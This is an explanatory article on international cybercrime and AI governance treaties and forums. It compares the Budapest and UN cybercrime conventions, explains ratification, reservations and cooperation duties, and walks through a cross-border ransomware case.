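# International treaties and forums on cyber security and AI safety, and how they fit together

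## What is a treaty forum, and which kinds deal with cyber security and AI?

International rules on cyber security and artificial intelligence come from a scattered set of treaties, United Nations bodies, summits and bilateral talks. No single treaty governs cyber security or AI safety. The two main treaties on cybercrime are the Budapest Convention of 2001 and the UN cybercrime convention of 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the Budapest Convention and a treaty on AI and human rights, the AI convention. To govern their hacking of one another, states have mostly endorsed voluntary standards, and most of their talks on AI end in non-binding statements.

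A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that have consented to it. A forum is a standing body or recurring meeting where states negotiate or review rules, whether or not those rules are binding. A treaty forum is either the committee that drafts a treaty or the conference where the treaty's members later meet to review how it works. Many forums on cyber security and AI are not tied to a treaty.

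### From negotiation to a binding rule

The UN cybercrime convention, for example, is still partway through the process. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, set up a committee to write it. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* dates the negotiations to 2022–2024. The Assembly adopted the text in December 2024.

Adoption settles a treaty's wording but does not yet bind anyone. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes two usual ways to adopt a text. An international organisation's main representative body can adopt it by resolution, as happened here. Alternatively, a special conference can adopt it by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule.

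The convention then opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, where 71 states and the European Union signed it, by the United Nations' count. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that the number of countries had reached 96 by 4 December 2026. This kind of signature expresses support for the text and an intention to move towards ratification. It does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty, so a long list of signatures is poor evidence of legal obligation. Signatories do have one limited duty under the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), which is to avoid, in good faith, acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until they decide whether to ratify it.

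Ratification is the later act by which a state consents to be bound. The government deposits a formal document with the treaty's official keeper, who for UN treaties is the Secretary-General. A constitution may require a vote in parliament first, but that vote has no international effect until the government deposits the document. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, which gives governments time to pass the laws they need but also lets them sign and then do nothing for years. A state that never signed can usually become bound in one step, called accession. The UN cybercrime convention closes for signature on 31 December 2026, and states that have not signed by then will have to use accession to join.

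A ratified treaty becomes binding only once it enters into force, and its text normally says when that happens. The UN cybercrime convention will enter into force on the ninetieth day after its fortieth ratification, and it has three so far. Some treaties also set conditions on which states ratify. The AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. If a treaty gives no date or condition, the presumption is that every negotiating state must consent before it enters into force.

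When a state joins a treaty that is already in force, the treaty begins to bind that state on a later date. Papua New Guinea joined the Budapest Convention on 6 May 2026, almost 22 years after the convention entered into force, and the convention began to bind it on 1 September, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). On that date it became a party, the legal word for a state that a treaty in force binds.

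### Reservations, declarations and protocols

Parties to the same treaty can have different obligations, mainly because a state can make reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter the effect of particular provisions for that state. All three states that have ratified the UN cybercrime convention (Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam) made reservations, and the Dutch government's treaty database publishes the texts (Overheid.nl, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Qatar does not consider itself bound by Articles 14 to 16, which deal with child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It cites Islamic law, its national legislation and its social values. Azerbaijan will treat unauthorised access to a computer as a crime only if the intruder breaches security measures with dishonest or criminal intent, a narrowing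 that the convention permits. All three states also rejected the clause that allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice.

A reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and a treaty may forbid reservations or allow only certain ones. Enforcing these limits is largely up to other states, which can object to a reservation. Qatar's reservation removes three whole offences, so an objection would not be surprising, but the database listed none as of July 2026.

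A declaration is supposed to explain how a state understands a provision without changing the provision's effect. A statement that tries to change a legal effect counts as a reservation, whatever the state calls it. Viet Nam declared that the cybercrime convention is not "self-executing", meaning that the text needs domestic law to give it effect. It added that it would implement the convention on the basis of cooperation agreements and reciprocity, which reads more like a condition than an explanation. Some treaties require declarations. Under the AI convention, each party has to say how it will deal with private companies, and Norway and Ukraine chose different answers, according to the texts on Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

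Protocols also make duties uneven between states. A protocol is a further treaty that adds to an existing one and binds only the states that accept it. On 2 June 2026, the Budapest Convention had 82 parties, while its first protocol, on racism and xenophobia, had 38. Only four states had ratified its second protocol, on electronic evidence, although another 48 had signed it. Parties to the Budapest Convention can therefore have quite different duties. States already plan to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol to the UN cybercrime convention, which is not yet in force.

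A framework convention sets general aims and leaves the specific duties to later protocols. This can speed up treaty-making because states do not have to renegotiate the basic agreement each time. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, followed in 1987 by the Montreal Protocol, which set specific duties on ozone-depleting substances. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons goes further and requires a joining state to accept at least two of its protocols. The AI convention has "framework" in its title but no protocol yet.

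### Resolutions, voluntary norms and summit declarations

Whether a document is a binding treaty depends on whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties, and its title is a poor guide to that. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules about treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, for example, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development is not. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations.

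A General Assembly resolution is ordinarily a recommendation to member states, but the Assembly can also decide how the UN itself operates, so its resolutions may have large practical effects. Two resolutions did so without requiring any government to change its behavior online. One created the committee that wrote the cybercrime convention. The other, resolution 80/16, endorsed the plan for the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on states' conduct in cyberspace.

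A voluntary norm is a standard of conduct that states endorse without making it law. The best-known set in this field is a list of 11 from a United Nations (2015) expert report. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply. The experts added that such norms do not try to prohibit anything international law otherwise allows, so breaking one is not in itself illegal, although the same act may also break a legal rule. The record of compliance is not encouraging. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, points to the apparently widespread planting of malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems.

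Summit declarations work in much the same way. Leaders or ministers endorse a text at the end of a meeting, but states don't ratify it, and the penalty for ignoring it is political. Declarations are therefore quick to produce, which is useful because AI changes fast. Non-binding texts can also become binding over time. Some provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights now bind states as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law. Few declarations have become binding this way, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

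### Why consensus gives each state a veto

Many of these forums decide by consensus, which means a text passes without a vote if no state formally objects. Any single state can therefore block a decision. In practice, the threat of an objection has much of its effect earlier, during drafting, when the chair removes wording that even one delegation cannot accept.

The UN's cyber talks show the drawbacks of requiring consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of government expert groups since 2004. Meyer lists four consensus reports, so two rounds ended without one, even though each group had only about 15 to 20 members. The working group that followed was open to every UN member. Its second round took four years and eleven week-long sessions to reach a final report in July 2025, and that report added no norm to the 2015 list.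 The advantage of consensus is that no government can later say it opposed the text.

States disagree about procedure as well as substance. Canada and Chile, in a paper with 42 co-sponsors, proposed settling disputes over admitting companies and campaign groups by majority vote when states could not reach consensus. Other states resisted, and the proposal was dropped. A similar dispute has held up the UN cybercrime convention. In January 2026, states could not reach consensus on the rules for the future conference of its parties, mainly because they disagreed about outside participation (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*).

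The General Assembly and treaty conferences can vote instead of seeking consensus. A two-thirds majority can adopt a treaty over the objections of a powerful state, but that state can then decline to ratify it. If the treaty would not work without it, negotiators have a strong reason to give that state something close to a veto.

### What states mean by cyber security, cybercrime and AI safety

UN documents usually describe cyber security as security "of and in the use of" information and communications technologies. They treat it as a matter of threats to international peace, such as sabotage of infrastructure, tampering with supply chains, and ransomware serious enough to disrupt a country. The 2025 report also mentions covert information campaigns, which relate to an old dispute over whether the subject includes content. Russia, which first brought the subject to the UN in the late 1990s,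 prefers the term "information security" and includes harmful content in it, while Western governments generally want to limit the subject to protecting networks and data.

Cybercrime means crime committed against or through computers, generally by private persons. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* describes how the Budapest Convention lists acts that each party must make criminal in its own law. The UN convention does this too, and neither treaty relies on a general definition of cybercrime. As its full title indicates, the UN convention also covers the sharing of electronic evidence of "serious crimes", which need not involve hacking.

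AI safety has no agreed legal meaning. At the first AI summit, in Britain in November 2023, governments used it mainly for severe harm from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control. A UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 instead used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which covered human rights, privacy and sustainable development but excluded military uses. Two governments can therefore both support AI safety but have different problems in mind. Protecting children stood out as a theme at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Proposals for an AI safety treaty generally use the summit's narrower sense.

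### The forums, sorted by the question each answers

| Question | Treaty or forum | What it does | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime by private persons | Budapest Convention and its committee of parties | Makes parties outlaw listed acts and help one another investigate | Yes, in force since July 2004 |
| Crime by private persons | UN cybercrime convention and its drafting committee | Sets similar duties for a worldwide membership | Not yet in force |
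| Conduct of states | Global Mechanism | Promotes and discusses the 11 norms | No |
| Civil AI | AI convention | Requires AI use to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not yet in force |
| Civil AI | Global Dialogue | Brings all UN members together to discuss AI rules | No |
| Civil AI | Scientific Panel | Assesses evidence on AI for the UN | No, it makes no rules |
| Civil AI | AI summits (Britain, South Korea, France, India) | Produce declarations and pledges | No |
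| Civil AI | G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Offers AI developers a code of conduct | No |
| Civil AI | OECD, a club of mostly rich states | Issues principles and compares policies | No |
| Civil AI | US–China incident channel | Carries warnings about serious AI incidents | No |
| Military AI | Talks under the conventional weapons convention | Consider limits on autonomous weapons | The convention does; no protocol in force covers these weapons |
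| Military AI | Summits on responsible military AI | Endorse principles for armed forces | No |

Some of these bodies are new. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first meetings of the mechanism's specialist groups for 7–11 December. The Global Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027. The incident channel dates from September 2026. It does not fit neatly in its row, because a serious AI incident between the United States and China could easily have a military side.

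As of early December 2026, no treaty in force is devoted to the safety of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The closest is the AI convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It had 21 signatories by late October, but only the European Union had ratified it. It cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if enough others ratified it in November, the earliest possible date would be March 2027. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which only partly overlap with frontier safety. The European Union's AI Act does regulate the most powerful general-purpose models, but it is EU legislation and does not bind governments elsewhere.

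## What must a state do under the cybercrime treaties?

The Budapest Convention (the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2001) and the UN cybercrime convention require largely the same things of a state. It must outlaw a list of acts, give its investigators powers to collect electronic evidence, claim jurisdiction over the offences, and help other parties with their cases. Long passages of the two treaties match almost word for word, except that the UN convention uses "information and communications technology system" where Budapest uses "computer system". Only the Budapest duties are binding today, because the UN convention is not yet in force.

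A typical article in either treaty requires each party to adopt "such legislative and other measures as may be necessary" to create an offence or a police power in its own law. The treaties don't make anyone a criminal by themselves. Article 21(8) of the UN convention leaves the exact description of each offence, and the defences to it, to national law. Two parties can therefore both comply even if their statutes differ slightly, which can cause trouble when one asks the other for help.

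### Which acts must a state make crimes?

| Act | Budapest Convention | UN cybercrime convention |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a computer system without right | Article 2 | Article 7 |
| Intercepting private transmissions of data | Article 3 | Article 8 |
| Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | Article 4 | Article 9 |
| Seriously hindering a system from working | Article 5 | Article 10 |
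| Supplying or possessing tools or passwords for these offences | Article 6 | Article 11 |
| Forging data so that it passes as authentic | Article 7 | Article 12 |
| Computer fraud | Article 8 | Article 13 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Article 9 | Article 14 |
| Grooming a child online | No provision | Article 15 |
| Sharing intimate images without consent | No provision | Article 16 |
| Laundering the proceeds | No provision | Article 17 |
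| Commercial-scale copyright infringement | Article 10 | No provision |

All of these offences require intent, a requirement that is awkward to apply when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Most also require the person to act "without right", meaning without permission or other legal justification. A state can narrow the basic hacking offence further, for example by punishing only intruders who get past a security measure.

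The offence on tools covers programs designed mainly for these crimes and applies only to people who intend a crime. Both treaties exempt authorised testing, since network defenders use much the same software as attackers.

The UN convention covers more kinds of fraud than Budapest. Budapest covers someone who causes a loss by manipulating data or interfering with a system. Article 13(c) of the UN convention adds deceiving a person through a computer system, which covers a swindler who talks a victim into a bank transfer over a messaging app without tampering with anything. The UN convention is also the first international treaty to recognise the intimate-images offence, according to the United Nations' *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi, Viet Nam* (2025). The offence protects adults who had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a state may limit it to cases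 where the offender meant to cause harm. Both treaties let a state exclude computer-generated images of children who do not exist from its offences on child abuse material.

The Budapest Convention is stricter in a few places. Article 13 requires penalties that include imprisonment, whereas Article 21 of the UN convention requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions and does not mention prison. Budapest also requires states to punish attempts at most of the offences, unless they opt out, while the UN convention lets each state decide whether to do so. Both treaties require states to make companies liable, but the liability can be civil or administrative instead of criminal.

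The Budapest Convention also limits exceptions more tightly than the UN convention. Article 42 lists the reservations a state may make and forbids all others. A party can opt out of parts of the child abuse article, such as possession, but not the whole article. The UN convention does not restrict reservations to a fixed list, so Qatar was able to try to exclude three whole offences when it ratified. The planned protocol to the UN convention could add more offences, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office.

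### What powers must investigators have?

Both treaties set out a series of increasingly intrusive powers. The mildest is a preservation order (Budapest Article 16, UN Article 25), which requires whoever holds specified data to keep it intact for up to 90 days. A state can allow renewals. The holder does not hand anything over at this stage, but the order stops evidence from disappearing while investigators seek permission to see it.

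A related power lets investigators quickly obtain just enough traffic data to identify the companies that carried a message and the path it took (Articles 17 and 26). Traffic data records where a communication came from, where it went, when and for how long, but not its content. Investigators need this information because attackers usually route their connections through several providers.

Authorities must be able to issue production orders (Articles 18 and 27), which require any person in their territory to hand over specified data in that person's possession or control. They must also be able to order a service provider that offers services in their territory to hand over subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and payment details. This applies even if the provider's headquarters are abroad.

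Under the search and seizure provisions (Articles 19 and 28), police must be able to search a computer, extend the search to another computer in the same country that is lawfully accessible from the first, copy what they find and make data inaccessible to the owner. They must also be able to order someone who knows how a system works, or how its owner protects it, to provide the information they reasonably need for the search.

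The last two powers operate in real time. Authorities must be able to collect traffic data (Articles 20 and 29) and intercept content (Articles 21 and 30). Content interception applies only to serious offences that each state chooses. A provider has to help only within its existing technical capability, so these articles do not require it to build new wiretapping equipment.

States can limit the offences for which they allow live traffic data to be intercepted. New Zealand joined the Budapest Convention in August 2025 and reserved the right not to make interception warrants for traffic data available for offences that carry less than seven years in prison, according to Overheid.nl's *Convention on Cybercrime*.

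Under Budapest Article 14 and UN Article 23, a state must generally make all these powers available for any crime committed with a computer, and for collecting electronic evidence of any other offence, such as phone records in a murder inquiry. Unlike Budapest, the UN convention also requires states to be able to trace, freeze and confiscate criminal proceeds, and forbids them from citing bank secrecy as a reason not to (Article 31).

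### When must a state claim jurisdiction?

Article 22 in each treaty requires a state to be able to prosecute offences committed in its territory or aboard its ships and aircraft. Neither treaty defines where a remote attack takes place. The country where the attacker was and the country where the damaged computer was can usually both claim the case. Both treaties direct states with competing claims to consult one another, but neither ranks the claims.

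The Budapest Convention requires a state to claim jurisdiction over offences that its nationals commit abroad, if the act is a crime where it happens or takes place outside any state's territory. A party may opt out, and New Zealand did so for offences that its law does not already cover abroad. The UN convention makes this kind of jurisdiction optional. It also lets a state claim jurisdiction over offences against its nationals or the state itself.

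Having jurisdiction over a crime doesn't give a country's police the right to operate abroad. Under Article 5 of the UN convention, a state has no right to exercise powers in another country that are reserved for that country's government. If the evidence or the suspect is in another country, the state has to ask that country for help.

### How must states help one another?

At least 55% of investigations involve a request for cross-border access to evidence, according to a European Commission text reproduced by EU Monitor.

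Extradition means handing a suspect to another country for trial or punishment. Under Article 24 of the Budapest Convention, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in both countries, unless they have agreed on a different threshold. Article 37 of the UN convention requires that the act be punishable in both countries but leaves any sentence threshold to national law and existing treaties. A state that extradites only under a treaty may use either convention as that treaty but is not required to.

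Many governments refuse to extradite their own citizens. A state that refuses for this reason must, if asked, submit the case to its own prosecutors, who must handle it as they would any comparable offence but can still decide that there is no case to bring. The Budapest Convention applies the same duty when a state refuses because it claims jurisdiction itself, and it requires the state to report the outcome.

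Mutual legal assistance is the formal process for one state to gather evidence for another. Each party names a central authority to receive requests. A request sets out the facts, the offence and the help wanted, and the receiving state carries it out under its own law. If the two states already have a treaty on mutual assistance, its procedures normally apply instead of these (Budapest Article 27, UN Article 40). The process can take months, and a hosting company may delete its logs much sooner.

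The Budapest Convention (Article 35) and the UN convention (Article 41) both require each state to have a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The contact point can arrange technical advice, help locate a suspect and, most importantly, have data preserved before the formal request arrives. A state must keep data it preserves for another state for at least 60 days. The United Nations calls its network of contact points the first global one, although Budapest's parties already run one among themselves. Under the UN convention, the contact point can also help obtain data in an emergency, which the convention defines as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety.

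The Budapest Convention creates a firmer duty than the UN convention to help other parties collect traffic data in real time. Under Article 33, parties "shall" provide this help, at least for offences where they would collect such data in a similar domestic case. The matching UN article uses the weaker phrase "shall endeavour".

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention also lets investigators obtain data stored in another party's territory without asking its government, if the data is public or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it consents voluntarily. It gives them no right to break into a foreign server. The UN convention has no equivalent provision.

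### Dual criminality and other grounds for refusal

Dual criminality is the rule that a state must help another only if the act is a crime in both countries. Under both treaties, the test depends on the conduct, not on what each country calls the offence (Budapest Article 25(5), UN Article 35(3)). If one country calls an act "computer sabotage" and the other calls it "criminal damage", the test is met.

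Dual criminality, the rule that an act must be a crime in both states, is close to a fixed requirement for extradition, though the UN convention allows a willing state to waive it. For mutual assistance, a state may refuse a request that fails the rule, but it can also choose to help. Neither treaty ordinarily lets a state require dual criminality before preserving data. A state may refuse preservation on this ground only if it has reserved the right to do so, the offence falls outside the treaty's own list, and it expects the rule not to be met when the other state later asks for disclosure.

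This is much of the reason for the common list of offences. If every party outlaws the same acts, dual criminality seldom blocks cooperation. Reservations weaken that effect. For instance, because of its reservation on hacking, Azerbaijan might have no matching crime when another state asks for help with a case of hacking into an unprotected system.

A state can also refuse to help for reasons unrelated to its criminal code. Both treaties let it decline if it judges that helping would prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests", which is a broad category. Budapest Article 27(4) also lets it refuse requests concerning political offences. The UN text has no general exception for these offences, but Article 40(22) removes any duty to help where there are substantial grounds for believing that the request was made to punish someone for their political opinions,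 race, religion, sex or similar characteristics.

Under the UN convention, a state may not refuse a request for cooperation on grounds of bank secrecy, or solely because the offence also involves tax, and it must consult the requesting state before refusing on the main grounds. Both treaties require it to give reasons. These rules make a refusal more awkward, but a government determined not to cooperate will find a permitted ground for refusing.

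### Which crimes does evidence sharing cover?

States must share electronic evidence of the offences in the UN convention and of any "serious crime" (Articles 35 and 40). Article 2(h) defines a serious crime as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The duty therefore covers emails about a kidnapping as well as the logs of a hacked server.

The Budapest Convention has no such threshold. Articles 23 and 25 cover electronic evidence of "a criminal offence", whatever the sentence, so on paper it goes further than the newer UN convention. For example, it covers text messages that prove an ordinary theft with a three-year maximum sentence, which the UN convention does not. The United Nations describes its convention as the first global framework for electronic evidence of all serious offences. That description is fair as to the convention's potential membership but overstates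 how new the legal idea is.

Whether a crime meets the four-year test depends on how severely a legislature chooses to punish it. Article 2(h) doesn't specify whose law counts, though presumably it is the law of the state running the investigation. A government that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could then ask another state for evidence of a "serious crime". Human rights objections to the convention centre on this possibility. The other state may refuse if the insult is legal there, but it doesn't have to, and dual criminality offers no protection when both governments jail people for the same kind of speech.

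### What safeguards apply?

The UN convention's safeguards are not obviously weaker in wording than those of the Budapest Convention. Budapest Article 15 requires states to provide adequate protection for human rights and to respect proportionality when they use their investigative powers. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include independent supervision, stated grounds and limits on how long a measure lasts. Article 24 of the UN convention contains almost the same requirements and adds a right to an effective remedy. It also applies the safeguards when a state uses these powers on another state's behalf. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression.

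Under Article 36, a state need not transfer personal data if doing so would break its own data protection law, and the recipient cannot pass the data to a third country without permission. The first Budapest treaty has no comparable article, although it lets a state attach conditions on confidentiality and use.

The UN convention's safeguards are weak on enforcement. They apply "in accordance with and pursuant to the domestic law" of each party, which gives a government with poor domestic protections some room to limit them. The Budapest Convention also relies on domestic law, but it cites the European Convention on Human Rights, and people in Council of Europe states can bring complaints under that convention to the European Court of Human Rights. This advantage is partly regional, because the court has no jurisdiction over parties such as Japan and Nigeria.

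### Who is bound, and what does the Second Additional Protocol add?

The Budapest Convention has 82 parties. Overheid.nl recorded two more accessions in September and October 2026. The convention will take effect for Seychelles on 1 January 2027 and for Kazakhstan on 1 February, which would bring the total to 84. The current parties include the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, but not China, India or Russia.

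According to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a state that did not help negotiate the Budapest Convention must first show that it has suitable laws, or at least a draft. It then needs an invitation, to which every existing party must consent. The UN convention, by contrast, is open to every state. *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* also describes Budapest's committee of parties, which assesses how members carry out the convention and issues guidance on applying it to new kinds of crime. Budapest also influences states that have not joined it. About 85% of states have drawn on it in drafting their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

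The convention's Second Additional Protocol is meant to speed up the collection of evidence. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* explains that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or a court decision, partly because the evidence is often in another country, or in several.

The *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* mainly changes the rules by letting investigators request information directly from companies abroad. According to the article headings in the copy on Lexaris, a legal database, Article 6 covers requests for domain name registration details and Article 7 covers subscriber information from service providers, but neither covers the content of messages. Under Article 8, one government gives effect to another's order for subscriber information or traffic data, and Article 9 provides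 for rapid disclosure of stored data in an emergency. The protocol also provides for joint investigation teams, testimony by video and its own data protection rules.

None of this is available yet, because the protocol needs five ratifications and has four. The Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026) announced the latest one in April, after those of Serbia, Japan and Hungary. Ratification is probably slow more because states need to change their laws than because they have doubts about the protocol, since CADE reports that 30 to 40 countries have been changing their laws to fit it.

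Two regional treaties impose some of the same duties. The African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014, in force since 2023, combines cybercrime with electronic commerce, data protection and national cyber security policy. It requires parties to outlaw attacks on computers and some kinds of content, including racist material, but on cooperation it mainly encourages them to make mutual assistance agreements with one another. The Arab League's 2010 convention on information technology offences is closer to Budapest in structure, with similar investigative powers, extradition rules and a 24-hour contact point. It outlaws more kinds of speech than Budapest does, including pornography in general and the spreading of terrorist groups' ideas, so a request under it is more likely to fail the dual criminality test in a country that protects expression more broadly.

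### A ransomware attack across three countries

Suppose criminals break into a hospital's network in Country A, encrypt its files and demand payment in cryptocurrency. They control the attack from a rented server in Country B. The main suspect is a citizen of Country C and lives there. Assume first that all three countries are parties to the Budapest Convention, and then that all three are parties to the UN convention and it has entered into force.

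Country A first identifies the offences. Under the Budapest Convention, the break-in is illegal access, encrypting the data is data interference and disabling the hospital's systems is system interference. The malware may fall under the article on tools. Articles 7 and 9 to 11 of the UN convention cover the corresponding offences. Neither treaty lists extortion, so whether the ransom demand is a crime depends on national law. The Council of Europe's *Milestones* records that the committee of Budapest parties adopted guidance on ransomware in November 2022. The UN convention has no such body of practice yet.

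Country A can claim jurisdiction because the damaged computers are on its territory. Country C can claim it too, because the suspect acted there.

Within hours, A's contact point calls its counterpart in B and asks B to preserve the server's data. B orders the hosting company to keep the data for at least 60 days, and generally cannot first demand proof that the conduct is a crime in both states (dual criminality). If B then finds that the connection ran through a provider in C, it must quickly give A enough traffic data to identify that provider. The two treaties work almost identically up to this point.

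The two treaties differ in how A can obtain the contents of the server. Under either one, A can send a mutual assistance request, and B will search the machine under its own law unless it has a ground for refusal. Budapest also lets A obtain data from someone with lawful authority to disclose it, if that person agrees. The suspect is unlikely to agree, but a company whose stolen files are on the server might be able to consent to the disclosure of its own data. If the Second Additional Protocol were in force between A and B, A could also ask the hosting company directly who had rented the server. Under the UN convention alone, A would generally have to go through B's government for that information, unless the hosting company also did business in A and A could order it to produce its subscriber records.

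The UN convention is more useful for recovering the ransom. Its definition of property includes virtual assets, and Articles 49 to 52 set out how A can ask another party to trace, freeze and confiscate the money. That party must then give "priority consideration" to returning the money so that A can compensate the hospital, but it does not have to return it. According to Digital Watch, states that cited the UN's anti-corruption convention during the drafting mostly wanted it as a guide to international cooperation.

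The Budapest Convention has no chapter on confiscation, so its parties have to use other treaties. The Council of Europe has a separate convention on criminal assets and adopted a new protocol to it in May (Plachta, 2026, *Council of Europe Adopts Additional Protocol to the Criminal Asset Recovery Convention*). The protocol extends confiscation powers to crypto-assets, according to Monaco Life's *Monaco assumes Council of Europe presidency*.

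Country A finally asks C to extradite the suspect. Hacking a hospital would easily pass Budapest's one-year test, and the UN convention requires only that both countries punish the act, subject to any minimum sentence in C's law. If C does not extradite its citizens, either treaty obliges it to put the case before its prosecutors when A asks, and A would send them the evidence from the server. If C refuses to search the suspect's home because doing so would harm its "essential interests", A can ask for reasons and consult with C, but it has no quick way to compel the search.

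The outcome changes most if C has joined only one of the treaties. If C is outside Budapest and has no mutual assistance treaty with A, A could still get the server in B preserved, but Budapest would not require C to help A, and any help with the suspect would be voluntary. The European Commission text on EU Monitor uses this lack of obligation as a main argument for the UN convention, which would give EU members a legal basis for cooperating with many countries where they now have none.

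## Why is the UN cybercrime convention disputed, and will it enter into force?

Russia proposed the UN cybercrime convention, and much of the suspicion around it comes from what Russia first asked for. The adopted text is far narrower. Critics now worry mainly about how repressive governments could use the powers it grants, and about a planned protocol that could bring back offences the negotiators rejected. The convention will probably enter into force, but perhaps not before 2028.

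### What Russia asked for and what it got

Russia helped draft the Budapest Convention but never signed it. Its stated objection was to Article 32, which lets investigators obtain some data stored abroad without asking the other government. OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals* cites a 2014 article in which a Russian official and a Russian academic argued that such investigations violate state sovereignty. Alexander Seger, who used to run the secretariat of the convention's committee of parties, doubts that this was the real reason. He argued in Just Security in October 2025 that Russia wanted state control over information and had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime. Seger is hardly neutral, but Russia's own drafts support his claim about state control.

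Russia lobbied for a UN treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010. It got only an expert group, which met seven times over the next decade without agreeing that a treaty was needed. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Russia presented a first draft in July 2016, at a St Petersburg forum for security chiefs under the auspices of the FSB, its domestic security service. Russia sent a version to the UN in 2017 and won the General Assembly vote in December 2019 that set up the drafting committee. The resolution passed with the votes of fewer than half of the UN's members.

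Digital Watch's *Russia submits a draft new cybercrime convention* counts 23 offences in the draft that Russia gave the committee in 2021, compared with nine in the Budapest Convention. The draft's offences included selling fake medicines and trafficking drugs. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) adds that the draft outlawed creating data "to mislead the user" and inciting subversive or "extremist" activities.

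Western governments had opposed a new treaty but joined the talks to shape its text. They largely succeeded, so the offences, investigative powers and cooperation rules come mostly from the Budapest Convention. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* recounts that in the last round Russia still wanted an article on extremism and on arms and drug trafficking. Russia got Article 4, which applies to crimes that a state must already outlaw under other UN treaties and creates no offence of its own. The state must ensure that those crimes are also illegal when committed through a computer system.

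At the final session in August 2024, Iran, with Russia's support, called votes to delete some of the human rights safeguards, all of which failed. The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus in December. Pavlova and colleagues attribute the sudden agreement more to negotiators' fatigue than to shared views, which would explain why the same arguments have returned so quickly.

Russia got some of what it wanted. The UN now has a binding treaty in this field, and its long title includes "information and communications technology systems" because Russia disliked the word "cybercrime". The convention also covers a wide range of electronic evidence, but *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) describes that as the main aim of many countries, so it was hardly a Russian victory.

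### The human rights objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and the technology company Cisco all spoke against the treaty, according to TechRadar's *New UN cybercrime treaty asks countries to share data and extradite suspects*. They said it would force countries to set up broad electronic surveillance without adequately protecting human rights.

Critics concerned about surveillance object mainly to Articles 29 and 30, which cover collecting traffic data and intercepting content in real time. Defenders reply that parties to the Budapest Convention have had nearly the same powers for two decades. Meduza also points out that states must be able to help with individual requests, not record everyone's communications. By contrast, Russia's "Yarovaya law" requires telecoms companies to store the content of all their users' messages for six months.

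That reply is right about the text but leaves out the difference in membership. Budapest's parties can keep a government out, whereas the UN convention is open to all, and Iran and North Korea have already signed it. Such governments don't need a treaty to spy on people at home, but the convention could help them get evidence from abroad, because Articles 35 and 40 require parties to share evidence of any "serious crime". New Zealand complained during the talks that these parts of the text went beyond fighting cybercrime.

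Defenders of the convention point to its grounds for refusing requests, especially Article 40(22), which covers requests made to punish someone for their political opinions. A government that wants to protect a dissident can therefore refuse. The protection is weaker if that government is friendly to the one asking, or if an overworked official does not notice that a fraud case is politically motivated. Seger, who thinks well of the safeguards, still expects that Russia may use the convention to pursue dissidents abroad, as he says it has done with other treaties.

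Critics also object that Article 24 leaves the safeguards on investigative powers largely to national law. Defenders point to Article 6, under which the convention cannot be interpreted as permitting the suppression of human rights. Seger regards the safeguards as a precedent for future UN treaties on crime. Iran forced votes on them, so it probably did not consider them worthless. However, the convention does not give individuals a court where they can bring complaints.

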